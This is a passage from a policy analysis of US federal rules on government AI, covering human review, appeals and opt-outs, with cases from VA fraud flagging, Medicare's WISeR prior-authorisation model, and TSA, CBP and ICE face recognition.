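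The citations probably explain much of the difference between the students and the caseworkers. A student could click on a quoted passage and see within seconds whether it supported the recommendation. The caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion without a source to check it against.

Citations are less useful for finding what the software missed. If the same program assembles the file for both the fraud system and the reviewer, and it fails to retrieve the appointment records, the reviewer will repeat the original mistake even if every citation is correct. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to search the original documents, and should preferably use a different kind of software from that used in the first decision. Models newer than GPT-4.1 would probably make fewer errors, but a reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them.

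### Green's objection to relying on people

Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main protection against harmful algorithms. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces its output, which is closest to sign-off in the table above. He argues first that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

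The second step is that when governments require human oversight anyway, officials and the public feel safe with a flawed system because a person is in charge, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies blamed the people using the system. Yet the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

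Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

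He considers review after the decision little better. People whom the decision has already harmed must request it, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The remedy can be slow, and the reviewer may be no better at judging the algorithm than the first official was.

Green would replace this reliance on individuals with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. If a system is so unreliable that staff must constantly overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

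The federal rules already do some of this. Agencies must test high-impact AI, assess its effects and stop using it if it does not comply. But neither memorandum explicitly requires evidence that staff catch the system's errors, or gives the public a say in whether an agency may use it. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget required impact assessments to consider failures that human users might cause, but the 2025 list of what an assessment must contain does not include this. In OPM's view, an official's independent review can take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category. This is close to the loophole that Green describes, because the promise of careful human review removes the other safeguards.

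### When people improve on the machine

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides good evidence that people can use an algorithm well. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomly selected subset of the 4,681 cases, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

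The workers did not simply follow the score, and children with high scores were no more likely to face an investigation. The teams' notes suggest that the tool drew attention to things it did not measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have alone. The estimate depends on modelling, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Green also acknowledges an evaluation of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

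The evidence from courts is weaker. *Man and machine* finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In the first randomised trial of such a score in a real court, judicial decisions matched its recommendations about 70% of the time, but the score did not significantly change the error rate. Grimon and Mills point out that an analysis of that trial covered only one judge.

Human decisions are also a poor fallback. *Man and machine* describes extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assign the cases at random. In a bail study it discusses, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of offending or failing to appear at almost the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Removing the AI from a decision can therefore make the outcome depend on which official gets the file. Green does not dispute that algorithms often predict better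 than people and does not propose a general ban.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person has information that the machine lacks. The social workers had information that their algorithm lacked, and the better bail judges seem to have used details in the case reports well. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had little except their own memory of the rules to check the chatbot's answers against.

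In a review after the decision, the reviewer would be able to settle the exact question behind the flag from the veteran's appointment records, without having to understand the model. None of these experiments tested a review with new evidence from the affected person, so its advantage is an inference. But it seems more reliable than expecting an employee to recognise a wrong flag from the file alone.

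Human review on request depends on people coming forward. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants responded to the lawsuit, according to Worledge and colleagues, and many people whose benefits stop may not respond either. VA could make up for some of this by fully reviewing a random sample of flagged cases, including those of veterans who never complained. That would show how often the system was wrong, and VA could give its reviewers a list of the mistakes to look for.

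## Appeal and remedy

Suppose a second VA employee reads the veteran's appointment records and agrees that the fraud flag was wrong. The payments resume only if someone has the authority and a procedure to change the decision. An appeal provides both, and the veteran can start one without waiting for VA to notice the mistake. The 2024 and 2025 memoranda each cover appeals in one short clause that relies heavily on agencies' existing appeal systems.

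### The two remedy clauses

The clauses are section 5(c)(v)(E) of the 2024 memorandum and section 4(b)(vi) of its replacement.

| Point | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People affected by rights-impacting AI | People affected by any high-impact AI, including AI that affects only safety |
| What the agency must offer | "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate" | "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts" |
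| Main qualification | "Where practicable" and consistent with law and government-wide guidance | "when appropriate" |
| Existing appeal channels | The agency may use and expand them, or set up new ones | The agency may extend or adapt them, consistent with law |
| If no appeal is possible | The agency must create "appropriate alternative mechanisms for human oversight" | No specific duty |
| Burden on the person | The process should not impose unnecessary burdens | The same |

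It is hard to judge whether replacing "where practicable" with "when appropriate" weakened the appeal requirement. An appeal is practicable if the agency has the staff, budget and time for it, and appropriate if it suits that kind of decision. In 2024, an agency could decline to offer appeals because they were too expensive, which on a strict reading it can no longer do. But an agency with plenty of staff can now decide that an appeal would be inappropriate, and the memorandum gives no test for that. Vought also put the phrase at the end of the sentence, after a comma, so it probably qualifies the human review as well as the appeal.

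Vought's newer clause is a little firmer about appeal because it names review and appeal separately. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget described human consideration for people who "would like to appeal or contest" the AI's effects, which an informal second look might satisfy. Under the newer clause, an agency that offers only a second look has arguably provided review but not appeal.

He was vaguer about what a successful appeal should achieve. His clause has "remedies" in its heading, but the sentence that imposes the duty mentions only review and appeal. The 2024 version provided for a "potential remedy". Neither version requires an agency to pay money a person missed or correct their records after they win, though the Blueprint called for both. Neither sets a deadline beyond "timely", requires payments to continue during an appeal, or entitles the person to see what the AI produced.

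The 2024 clause required an agency that considered an appeal impracticable to create some other form of oversight. This duty mattered most for decisions that take effect before anyone can appeal. If a screening system wrongly singles out a traveller, for example, they may miss their flight before an appeal begins. The agency could have met the duty by posting a supervisor at the checkpoint who could overrule the system. Now, an agency that decides an appeal is not appropriate need only meet its general duty of human oversight.

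### What agencies reported about appeals

OMB asks agencies on the inventory form whether an affected person can contest the AI system's outcome through an established process. According to AI Analytics' count, agencies had such a process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and were still working on one for 78. They marked the question not applicable for 34 and left it blank for the rest.

Of the eight safeguards on the form, agencies had appeals in place for the fewest uses. They had each of the other seven in place for at least 37. Agencies answered "not applicable" only for appeals and fail-safes, and did so more than three times as often for appeals. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that the Department of Homeland Security had also often left out the answer when its 2024 form asked about appeals for people affected by AI.

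"Not applicable" is sometimes a reasonable answer. For example, VA's deployed high-impact uses include software that helps doctors review the results of colonoscopies and breast examinations. A patient who doubts such a result needs a second medical opinion, and a formal appeal against the software would add little. In other cases the law may rule out an appeal, and at least one agency answered "Appeal Precluded by Law".

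In its July 2026 update, the Department of Homeland Security raised its classification of "Answer Engine", a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), to high-impact and said the tool had gone live on 11 June. In the same update, FedScoop reported, the department described an appeal process as not applicable, which is an odd answer for such a tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or losing the freedom to travel.

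The department may have meant that TSA officers make the decisions and the tool only answers their questions. But by calling the tool high-impact, it accepted that the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, presumably on travellers. Homeland Security already runs the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which handles complaints from people who have had trouble at airport screening or the border. It could have extended that programme to cover the tool, as the 2025 clause allows. This would not have helped travellers in time for their current flight, but it might have prevented the same trouble on their next trip.

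#### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, including appeals, and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

VA had completed the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. VA's press secretary told Military Times that the department discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance. AI Analytics' count may not include VA's later answers, so the number of blanks has probably fallen considerably. But a completed answer may be only "in progress", so the number of working appeal processes remains unclear.

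The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses each met some of the requirements, but neither entry had information about an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

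The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates at the time of FedScoop's report. By AI Analytics' count, the two departments account for 169 high-impact uses, or 38% of the total. Many of those uses are in law enforcement, where a person may urgently need to contest a false match. Brookings, also in April, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards.

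Under the memorandum, an agency without an appeal process on 4 April had to switch the system off, obtain a waiver from its Chief AI Officer, or conclude that an appeal was not appropriate. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, and the one it described excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Some agencies retired systems, but most of those without an appeal process seem either to have treated an appeal as inappropriate or to have missed the deadline. Agencies must publish their reasons for a waiver, but not for finding an appeal inappropriate.

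### How VA's appeal system would handle the suspension

VA has a large appeal system for benefit decisions and would almost certainly use it for decisions involving AI. Since 2019, a veteran who disagrees with a decision has had three ways to challenge it, and normally has a year to do so.

| Route | Who decides | New evidence | Likely result for the suspended payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim | VA claims staff | Required, and it must be relevant | The appointment records go in and probably settle the matter |
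| Higher-level review | A more senior VA reviewer | Not allowed | The reviewer sees the same questionnaire and the same Texas address |
| Appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals | A veterans law judge | Allowed on two of the Board's three tracks | The records can go in, but a decision may take a year or more |

The supplemental claim would suit the veteran best. The veteran fills in a form and attaches the appointment records. A claims employee checks whether the records are new and relevant, gathers any other evidence the claim needs and decides the claim again. If VA accepts the explanation, it should restore the payments and pay the missed months. If it refuses, the veteran can appeal to the Board and then to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. VA aims to finish supplemental claims in about 125 days on average, so even a veteran who wins at the first attempt could miss four monthly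 payments.

A veteran who wants a person to take another look might well choose higher-level review instead, because the name suggests that. The request would probably fail, because the reviewer is not allowed to consider the appointment records. Without them, a psychologist 1,000 miles away would look as suspicious in the human review as in the AI system's. A careful reviewer might notice that VA should have asked for the records and send the case back, but the veteran could not count on that.

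A person may also be unable to start an appeal, because VA could describe the suspension as a temporary step in an investigation and argue that it has not yet made an appealable decision. An agency could then technically comply with Vought's clause while a person goes without money for as long as the investigation lasts. The memorandum refers to "AI-enabled decisions" without explaining whether a suspension is one.

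These steps do not depend on AI, so the veteran does not have to prove that VA used an AI system or understand how it works, and the claims employee can decide the case from the appointment records alone. But the employee may never learn that an AI system raised the suspicion, particularly if VA does not keep the flag in the claims file. VA would then pay the veteran without telling the fraud team that its system had made a mistake.

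VA could easily fix this by putting the AI output in the appeal file and asking the employee to record whether the output was correct. The 2025 clause permits such a change ("extend or adapt") but does not require it. An agency whose ordinary appeal system covers the decision can leave that system unchanged.

### Appeals in Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a much larger test of AI and appeals in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduced prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, for certain procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. In each state, one private technology company handles the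 requests, using tools such as AI and machine learning.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the process in a handbook for doctors and suppliers, CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026). A request that runs into trouble goes through these steps:

1. The doctor sends the request and medical records to the company, or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards them.
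2. The company compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It is supposed to answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.
3. If the company refuses, the doctor can send more evidence and try again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The doctor can also ask to discuss the case with another clinician.
4. If the company still refuses, the doctor can treat the patient anyway, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to pay.
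5. The claims contractor denies the claim because the company's refusal is on file.
6. The doctor or the patient can now appeal the denied claim. The contractor hears the first appeal. Later appeals go to a separate contractor, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient first. The company then reviews the records before Medicare pays, and the doctor or patient can appeal if it denies the claim.

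CMS can therefore accurately say that WISeR preserves every right of appeal. But the right applies to a denied claim, and there is no claim until the patient has been treated. A patient who cannot risk the bill will usually go without the procedure and never reach step 6. The bill may be large, since Medicare also refuses to pay for associated services such as anaesthesia. Before treatment, only the doctor can contest the refusal, and the patient depends on the doctor having the time.

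#### Incentives and safeguards

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, while CMS wants companies to approve requests automatically where possible. This division of work is sensible because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, but a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain. However, the review happens before the decision, and the clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals.

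The companies receive a share of the savings from their reviews. If a company reverses a refusal on resubmission, or the refusal is overturned on appeal, CMS pays nothing for it and can take back money it has already paid. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and cuts their payments for inaccurate ones. The companies bear the cost of repeated requests, which gives them another reason to decide correctly the first time.

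These penalties are a good idea, and VA's appeal system has nothing like them. But the one tied to appeals applies only when someone appeals, so if a wrongly refused patient doesn't, the company keeps its payment unless an audit happens to include that case.

The trial's early results were poor. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made CMS records public. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reported that the records showed 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days, against the planned three. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) found widespread delays and denials in about 1,000 pages of the records, along with reports of harm to patients. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients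 described similar problems to KFF Health News, and that some called the trial "horrendous".

The number of denials does not show how many were wrong. CMS chose these procedures because of past fraud and overuse. Yaver (2026), a strong critic of WISeR, accepts in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that Medicare's paying for each service can encourage unnecessary care. Some denials will have spared patients a pointless operation. The delays are harder to defend because they also affected people whose treatment met every rule.

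Medicare law provides WISeR's appeals, so they would exist without OMB's memorandum. This is fortunate for patients, because the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, rarely applies the high-impact label. FedScoop found that only two of the nearly 450 uses in the department's latest inventory were labeled high-impact.

### How many wrong decisions get corrected

An appeal system can reach the right answer in nearly every case it hears and still leave most mistakes in place. Consider only the people who received a wrong decision. The share of them who get it corrected is:

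**share who learn they have grounds to appeal × share of those who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed**

Suppose, for illustration, that VA's fraud system leads to 1,000 wrongful suspensions. If 60% of the veterans learn enough to see that they have grounds to appeal, 30% of those appeal and 70% of the appeals succeed, then 600 veterans know they have grounds, 180 appeal and 126 get their money back. Appeals correct 12.6% of the errors. The table shows how that share changes if VA improves different parts of the process.

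| Illustrative case | Learn of grounds | Appeal | Succeed | Corrected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 70% | 126 |
| Appeal staff never make a mistake | 60% | 30% | 100% | 180 |
| VA sends individual notices | 90% | 30% | 70% | 189 |
| The notices also give the reason for the flag, and appealing becomes easier | 90% | 50% | 80% | 360 |

Because the three shares multiply, the result cannot exceed the smallest of them. Perfect appeal staff would help only 54 more veterans than the starting point, since the other 820 never appeal. Individual notice would help slightly more in this example, even if staff still made mistakes. OMB kept the appeal and dropped the notice. Dropping the notice lowers the first share and probably the other two, because people who do not know what went wrong are less likely to appeal and more likely to send the wrong evidence if they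 do.

#### Real appeal rates

The best figures for comparison come from Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare patients. Because the insurers are private companies, their record is only a rough guide to how an agency would behave. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that they fully or partly refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and when they did, the insurers fully or partly overturned the refusal 81.7% of the time. Appeals therefore changed about 9.6% of all refusals, and the rest stood.

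The 9.6% is a share of all refusals, including those that were right, and nobody knows how many were. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected about 11.7% of the errors. The true share is probably higher, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some reversals happen because the doctor sends a missing document, so the insurer may have been right to refuse the original request. Still, an overturn rate above 80% makes it hard to believe that nearly all the refusals that nobody appealed were right.

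Appeals to federal agencies succeed less often, and the success rate depends on the stage. When Social Security denies a disability claim, a different examiner first reconsiders the file. In recent years, roughly 15% of these reconsiderations have led to an award. Roughly half of the applicants who go on to a hearing before an administrative law judge have won. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has granted roughly a third of the appeals it decided and sent about another third back for more work.

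These rates cannot replace the 70% in the example, because that figure covers only people who received a wrong decision, while the agencies' rates also include people they rightly refused. The difference between Social Security's two stages is more informative. By the time of a hearing, the applicant has often added medical evidence, found a representative or become sicker, and can speak to the judge directly. Applicants with weaker cases may also have dropped out. An agency that cites an existing appeal process as its safeguard for AI should specify which stage it means, because a quick second look at the same file is the cheapest stage to offer and changes the fewest decisions.

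The example also shows how weak the appeal penalty in WISeR could be. If a company wrongly refused 1,000 patients and appeals corrected 126 of the refusals, the company would keep its payment for the other 874, except any corrected through resubmission or an audit. Resubmitting is easier than appealing and probably corrects many more refusals.

### Errors that affect many people

In the example, the 126 veterans' successful appeals do not help the other 874, even if the same faulty assumption about distance caused every suspension. A Board decision settles one veteran's case and does not bind VA in other cases. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims can set precedents and hear class actions, but a case may take years to reach it. Medicare appeals also usually decide one claim at a time.

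This matters more with AI than with human staff because one model can repeat the same mistake in every office, while individual employees make different mistakes. VA's tool for filling in memos on toxic exposure has helped with more than 181,000 forms, and VA reports 98.12% accuracy, according to Air Force Times. If that figure is the share of forms without errors, about 3,400 forms contained an error. Staff may have corrected many of these before they affected a claim. But if the rest had a common cause, such as the tool misreading one type of service record, veterans across the country would each have to find and appeal the error separately.

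GAO warned that the lack of transparency in AI could make errors hard to detect if VA automates more of its claims work. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, a veterans' organisation, told Military Times that VA should recheck its systems a month, six months and a year after it starts using them. Such checks could reveal errors that no veteran had noticed.

CMS itself noticed problems in WISeR within weeks because it could see many decisions at once. Between January and March 2026, it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denials that it questioned, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026). Few appeals could have finished by then, as WISeR only covered treatment from 15 January. The public did not see the letters until October, when EFF obtained them through its lawsuit. *New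 Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) argued that the records show a need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

Appeals can still help an agency find a systematic error if it records why people win. Suppose VA recorded the cause of each of the 126 reversals. Long before the last one, it would see that the system was flagging veterans who saw their psychologists by video. It could then search for other suspended veterans who had video appointments, check their appointment records and restore their payments without waiting for them to appeal. This could raise the number of corrected errors from 126 to nearly 1,000 without improving the appeal process.

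The 2025 memorandum comes close to requiring this. Agencies must monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, where feasible, and act on what they find. But neither the monitoring clause nor the appeals clause links monitoring to appeals, so an agency can monitor its system without looking at any appeals. The method also works only when an error has a recognisable cause. Errors from a fraud rule based on distance are easy to trace in the data, but if a language model left a different fact out of each summary, VA would have to reread the files to find the people affected.

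## Opt-out

Suppose the veteran appeals and VA restores the payments. The psychologist is still in Texas, so the fraud system may flag the next questionnaire too. With an opt-out, the veteran could ask VA in advance to have an employee check that questionnaire without the AI.

An opt-out replaces the AI with an employee and leaves the rest of the service unchanged. A person opts out before there is a decision to appeal, and the employee may still make a bad one. Declining the service also avoids the AI, but a veteran who withdraws a claim gives up the money, and a traveller who stays home misses the trip.

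Refusing consent is closer to opting out, but an agency that needs consent cannot use the AI until the person agrees, whereas an opt-out lets it go ahead until the person objects. Many people say nothing, because they are in a hurry or have never heard of the system, so they often get whichever process is the default.

### The 2024 clause

In section 5(c)(v)(F) of its 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to let people "conveniently opt-out" of rights-impacting AI in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The mechanism had to be prominent, readily available and accessible, so a line in a privacy policy would not have been enough. Agencies also had to try to ensure that the mechanism did not create discriminatory burdens. An online-only opt-out, for example, might exclude many older claimants. When agencies consulted the public about a system,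 they had to ask about the opt-out procedure too.

OMB exempted AI from the opt-out requirement if it was used solely against fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or in criminal investigations. In a footnote, OMB added that other guidance might still require an opt-out for some of these uses, such as checking identity with biometrics (physical characteristics like faces and fingerprints).

OMB gave Chief AI Officers two extra grounds for waiving the opt-out. The first was that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because it had a disparate impact on a legally protected group. Showing this would require evidence about how staff treat different groups, which an agency may never have collected. The second was that an opt-out would impose "undue hardship on the agency". This is much easier to argue, and a determined agency could probably have used it to avoid most opt-outs.

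### Why the veteran could not have opted out

Because VA's system looks only for fraud, VA could have refused the veteran's request in 2024 without a waiver or a showing that a human check was impracticable. If the same software had also extracted medical evidence from the questionnaire, it would not have been used "solely" for fraud detection, and the veteran could have asked for an employee to do the extraction. VA could still have run the fraud check.

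OMB had an obvious reason for the exception, since a dishonest company would opt out of the system most likely to catch it. But an employee still checks anyone who opts out, so the company gains only if employees are easier to fool than the software. They probably are for some kinds of fraud, because an employee who reads one file at a time will not notice that the same company has submitted hundreds of nearly identical questionnaires, while software can. The argument is weaker for a rule about the distance between two addresses, which an employee can check just as well from a single file.

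A human check might not have helped the veteran much, since an employee could find the Texas address just as suspicious. A note on the file explaining the distance might help more.

### The pilot exemption

In 2025, Vought kept a similar choice only for small, temporary pilots that are exempt from the minimum practices. When possible, the agency must let people who may interact with the AI "opt into and out of" the pilot and give them enough notice to make an informed decision. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

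In some respects this is stronger than the 2024 clause. "Opt into" suggests that people should join by choice, which is close to consent, and the 2024 clause did not itself require enough notice for an informed decision. But "when possible" and the reference to people who "interact" with the AI give agencies a lot of discretion. The veteran never interacts with the fraud system, so VA could pilot it on the veteran's claim without offering a choice. Vought also set no maximum size or length for a pilot.

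Oddly, an agency has to offer people a human alternative, when possible, if it wants to skip the minimum practices during a pilot, but not if it follows all of them. This makes some sense, because the agency may not have fully tested a system it is piloting, and the alternative costs little while the old process is still running, as it usually is. But a system that passes its tests on average can still work badly for some people, and they lose the choice when the agency puts the system into full use.

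Agencies can still offer an opt-out voluntarily. Face recognition is the best example, because the Department of Homeland Security uses it in several settings and lets people refuse in only some of them.

### Airport checkpoints

When the White House announced the 2024 memorandum, it gave the example of airport travellers, who would still be able to opt out of face recognition at Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints without delay or losing their place in line. TSA already offered this choice and has kept it since OMB dropped the general requirement.

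At TSA's identity check, the CAT-2 machine reads the traveller's licence or passport, takes a photo of the traveller and compares it with the one on the ID. As *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026) explains, inserting the ID turns on the camera, so a traveller who wants to refuse must say so first. The officer then turns the camera off and compares the traveller with the ID by eye. TSA says that this manual check takes no longer and that the agency does not photograph anyone under 18.

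In April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 of these face-matching machines at more than 250 airports and planned to expand to more than 400. It also runs a smaller programme, Touchless ID, at 65 airports. Members of PreCheck, TSA's scheme for quicker screening, can sign up through an airline profile, and a camera then matches them with photos the government already holds. TSA therefore asks for consent in the smaller programme but relies on an opt-out in the one that most travellers encounter.

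#### Evidence from travellers

The most detailed evidence on the opt-out comes from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns about the harms of AI. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, analysed 420 survey responses about flights from March 2024 to early June 2025. Of these respondents, 411 gave a clear answer about whether they had asked to opt out:

| What happened | Respondents |
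|---|---|
| Asked to opt out and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked and did not succeed | 29 |
| Asked but were unsure of the result | 13 |
| Did not know they could opt out | 83 |
| Went through the scan before they had a chance to ask | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Did not ask and gave none of these reasons | 8 |

Most travellers who asked to opt out of the scan succeeded. But 166 of the 174 who did not ask gave a reason other than being content with the scan, so TSA should not assume that travellers who don't ask to opt out have agreed to it.

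The survey cannot show how common these experiences are among all travellers. The League recruited people through its website, newsletters and social media, and its campaign told them about the right to opt out. Respondents were probably better informed than the average traveller, and those with a bad experience had more reason to reply. The table may therefore understate the share of travellers who don't know they can opt out and overstate the share who have confrontations with officers.

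Campaigners often quote the survey's figure that TSA officers did not tell 99% of respondents about the opt-out. That figure is based on only four people reporting that an officer asked for their verbal consent. An opt-out does not require officers to ask for consent, and a good sign could tell people what they need to know. The figures on signs are more useful. In the survey, 44.5% of respondents saw a sign about the right to opt out, and 26% said they received clear information about the programme. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes the writer Redmon's argument that signs often use vague terms such as "biometric identity technology" for face recognition.

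How opting out went also depended on the officer. Two respondents described opting out at the Las Vegas airport in March 2025. One officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." The other closed her lane, took the traveller's documents away for five minutes, spent another five examining them, and suggested allowing the photo next time. Elsewhere, 29 respondents reported that an officer told them it was "too late" to opt out. Another 23 reported receiving false information, including that the scan was mandatory or that opting out would put them on a list. After opting out, 27 respondents went through extra manual screening, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight.

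Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, also found evidence in May 2025 that TSA had not consistently followed its own policies. They identified only 97 complaints to TSA about face recognition over about ten months. But TSA's complaint system had no category for the technology, so the low number is weak evidence that the opt-out was working well. TSA says it posts signs and is adding clearer language to the machines' screens.

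#### The opt-out today

In late November 2026, Miller (2026) wrote in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that travellers could still refuse the scan, almost certainly without major repercussions.

Some data from travellers who refuse the live photo still enters the system, because the machine reads their ID. In September 2026, Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the supplier of the CAT-2 machines had extracted images of passports and driver's licences while fixing problems, without TSA's knowledge. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, highlight the inspector general's finding of a "significant weakness" in privacy protection. According to van der Velde, the auditors also found that TSA deleted images on time in routine operations. Opting out would have kept a traveller's live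 photo out of the machine, but the supplier could still have extracted the image of their licence.

TSA may find it harder to offer this choice as checkpoints change. Liang reports in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (2026) that the agency is introducing biometric e-gates. A traveller who refuses the scan at a gate with no officer will need a staffed lane. TSA can keep its promise about their place in line only if that lane moves as fast as the e-gate.

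### Borders

Under a rule in force since 26 December 2025, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can require a photo from non-citizens who enter or leave the country, but US citizens may opt out. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens* notes that the rule removed limits on which ports could collect biometrics from people leaving, along with references to pilot programmes. According to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025), CBP had piloted the exit checks at 57 airports.

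The cameras cannot distinguish travelers who have the right to refuse from those who do not. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit* explains that shared cameras often photograph everyone who passes, and cameras at boarding gates take the picture as passengers approach, so a citizen who wants an officer to check their passport instead must say so early. CBP says it posts signs about this at every location, but NTD's *DHS Expands Facial Recognition to All US Ports of Entry* reports that the agency has acknowledged notice may be inadequate at some. According to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*, CBP deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours but keeps non-citizens' face data for up to 75 years.

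A non-citizen who refuses face recognition may be denied entry or violate the terms of their immigration status. The people CBP wants to find, those who use false documents or overstay their visas, would have the most reason to opt out. That is a good argument for a compulsory identity check, but the check need not use face recognition. CBP says it will verify a person's identity in another way when the system cannot match their face for technical reasons, but non-citizens have no right to choose that alternative.

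Most public comments on the proposed rule in 2021 opposed it, and Homeland Security made no substantive changes to the final version, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told the outlet that Congress could not have intended to authorise face recognition in laws it passed more than two decades ago, when the technology was at an early stage.

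### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) offers no opt-out when its agents scan people's faces in the street with the Mobile Fortify app. A traveller can avoid an airport camera by not flying, but someone an agent stops has not asked for a service they could decline.

In a coalition letter, the privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that ICE agents could apparently treat a match in the app as definitive proof of a person's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicted it. If so, showing an identity document does not work as a human alternative, because the agent can trust the app over the document. EPIC (2026) also reported that ICE keeps the data for 15 years.

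The 2024 clause might not have helped, because ICE could have argued that an opt-out was impracticable during a street stop, or the Department of Homeland Security could have waived the requirement. The clause also had an exception for criminal investigations, but it would not have covered every scan, because checking someone's immigration status is often a civil matter.

More people may soon face such scans. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that uses facial recognition to check immigration status. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, described a Homeland Security document with plans to give the technology to local police, whom OMB's memoranda do not bind.

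The table compares the department's main uses of face recognition on the public.

| Use | If the person says nothing | If the person refuses | How long the agency keeps the photo or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA Touchless ID | No scan, since travellers must sign up | Ordinary identity check | Up to 24 hours after scheduled departure |
| TSA checkpoint camera | Scan | An officer compares face and ID | TSA says it deletes photos except in limited cases |
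| CBP, US citizens | Scan | An officer checks the passport | Up to 12 hours |
| CBP, non-citizens | Scan | Possible refusal of entry or violation of status | Up to 75 years |
| ICE Mobile Fortify | Scan | ICE does not allow refusal | 15 years |

### Homeland Security's directive and bills in Congress

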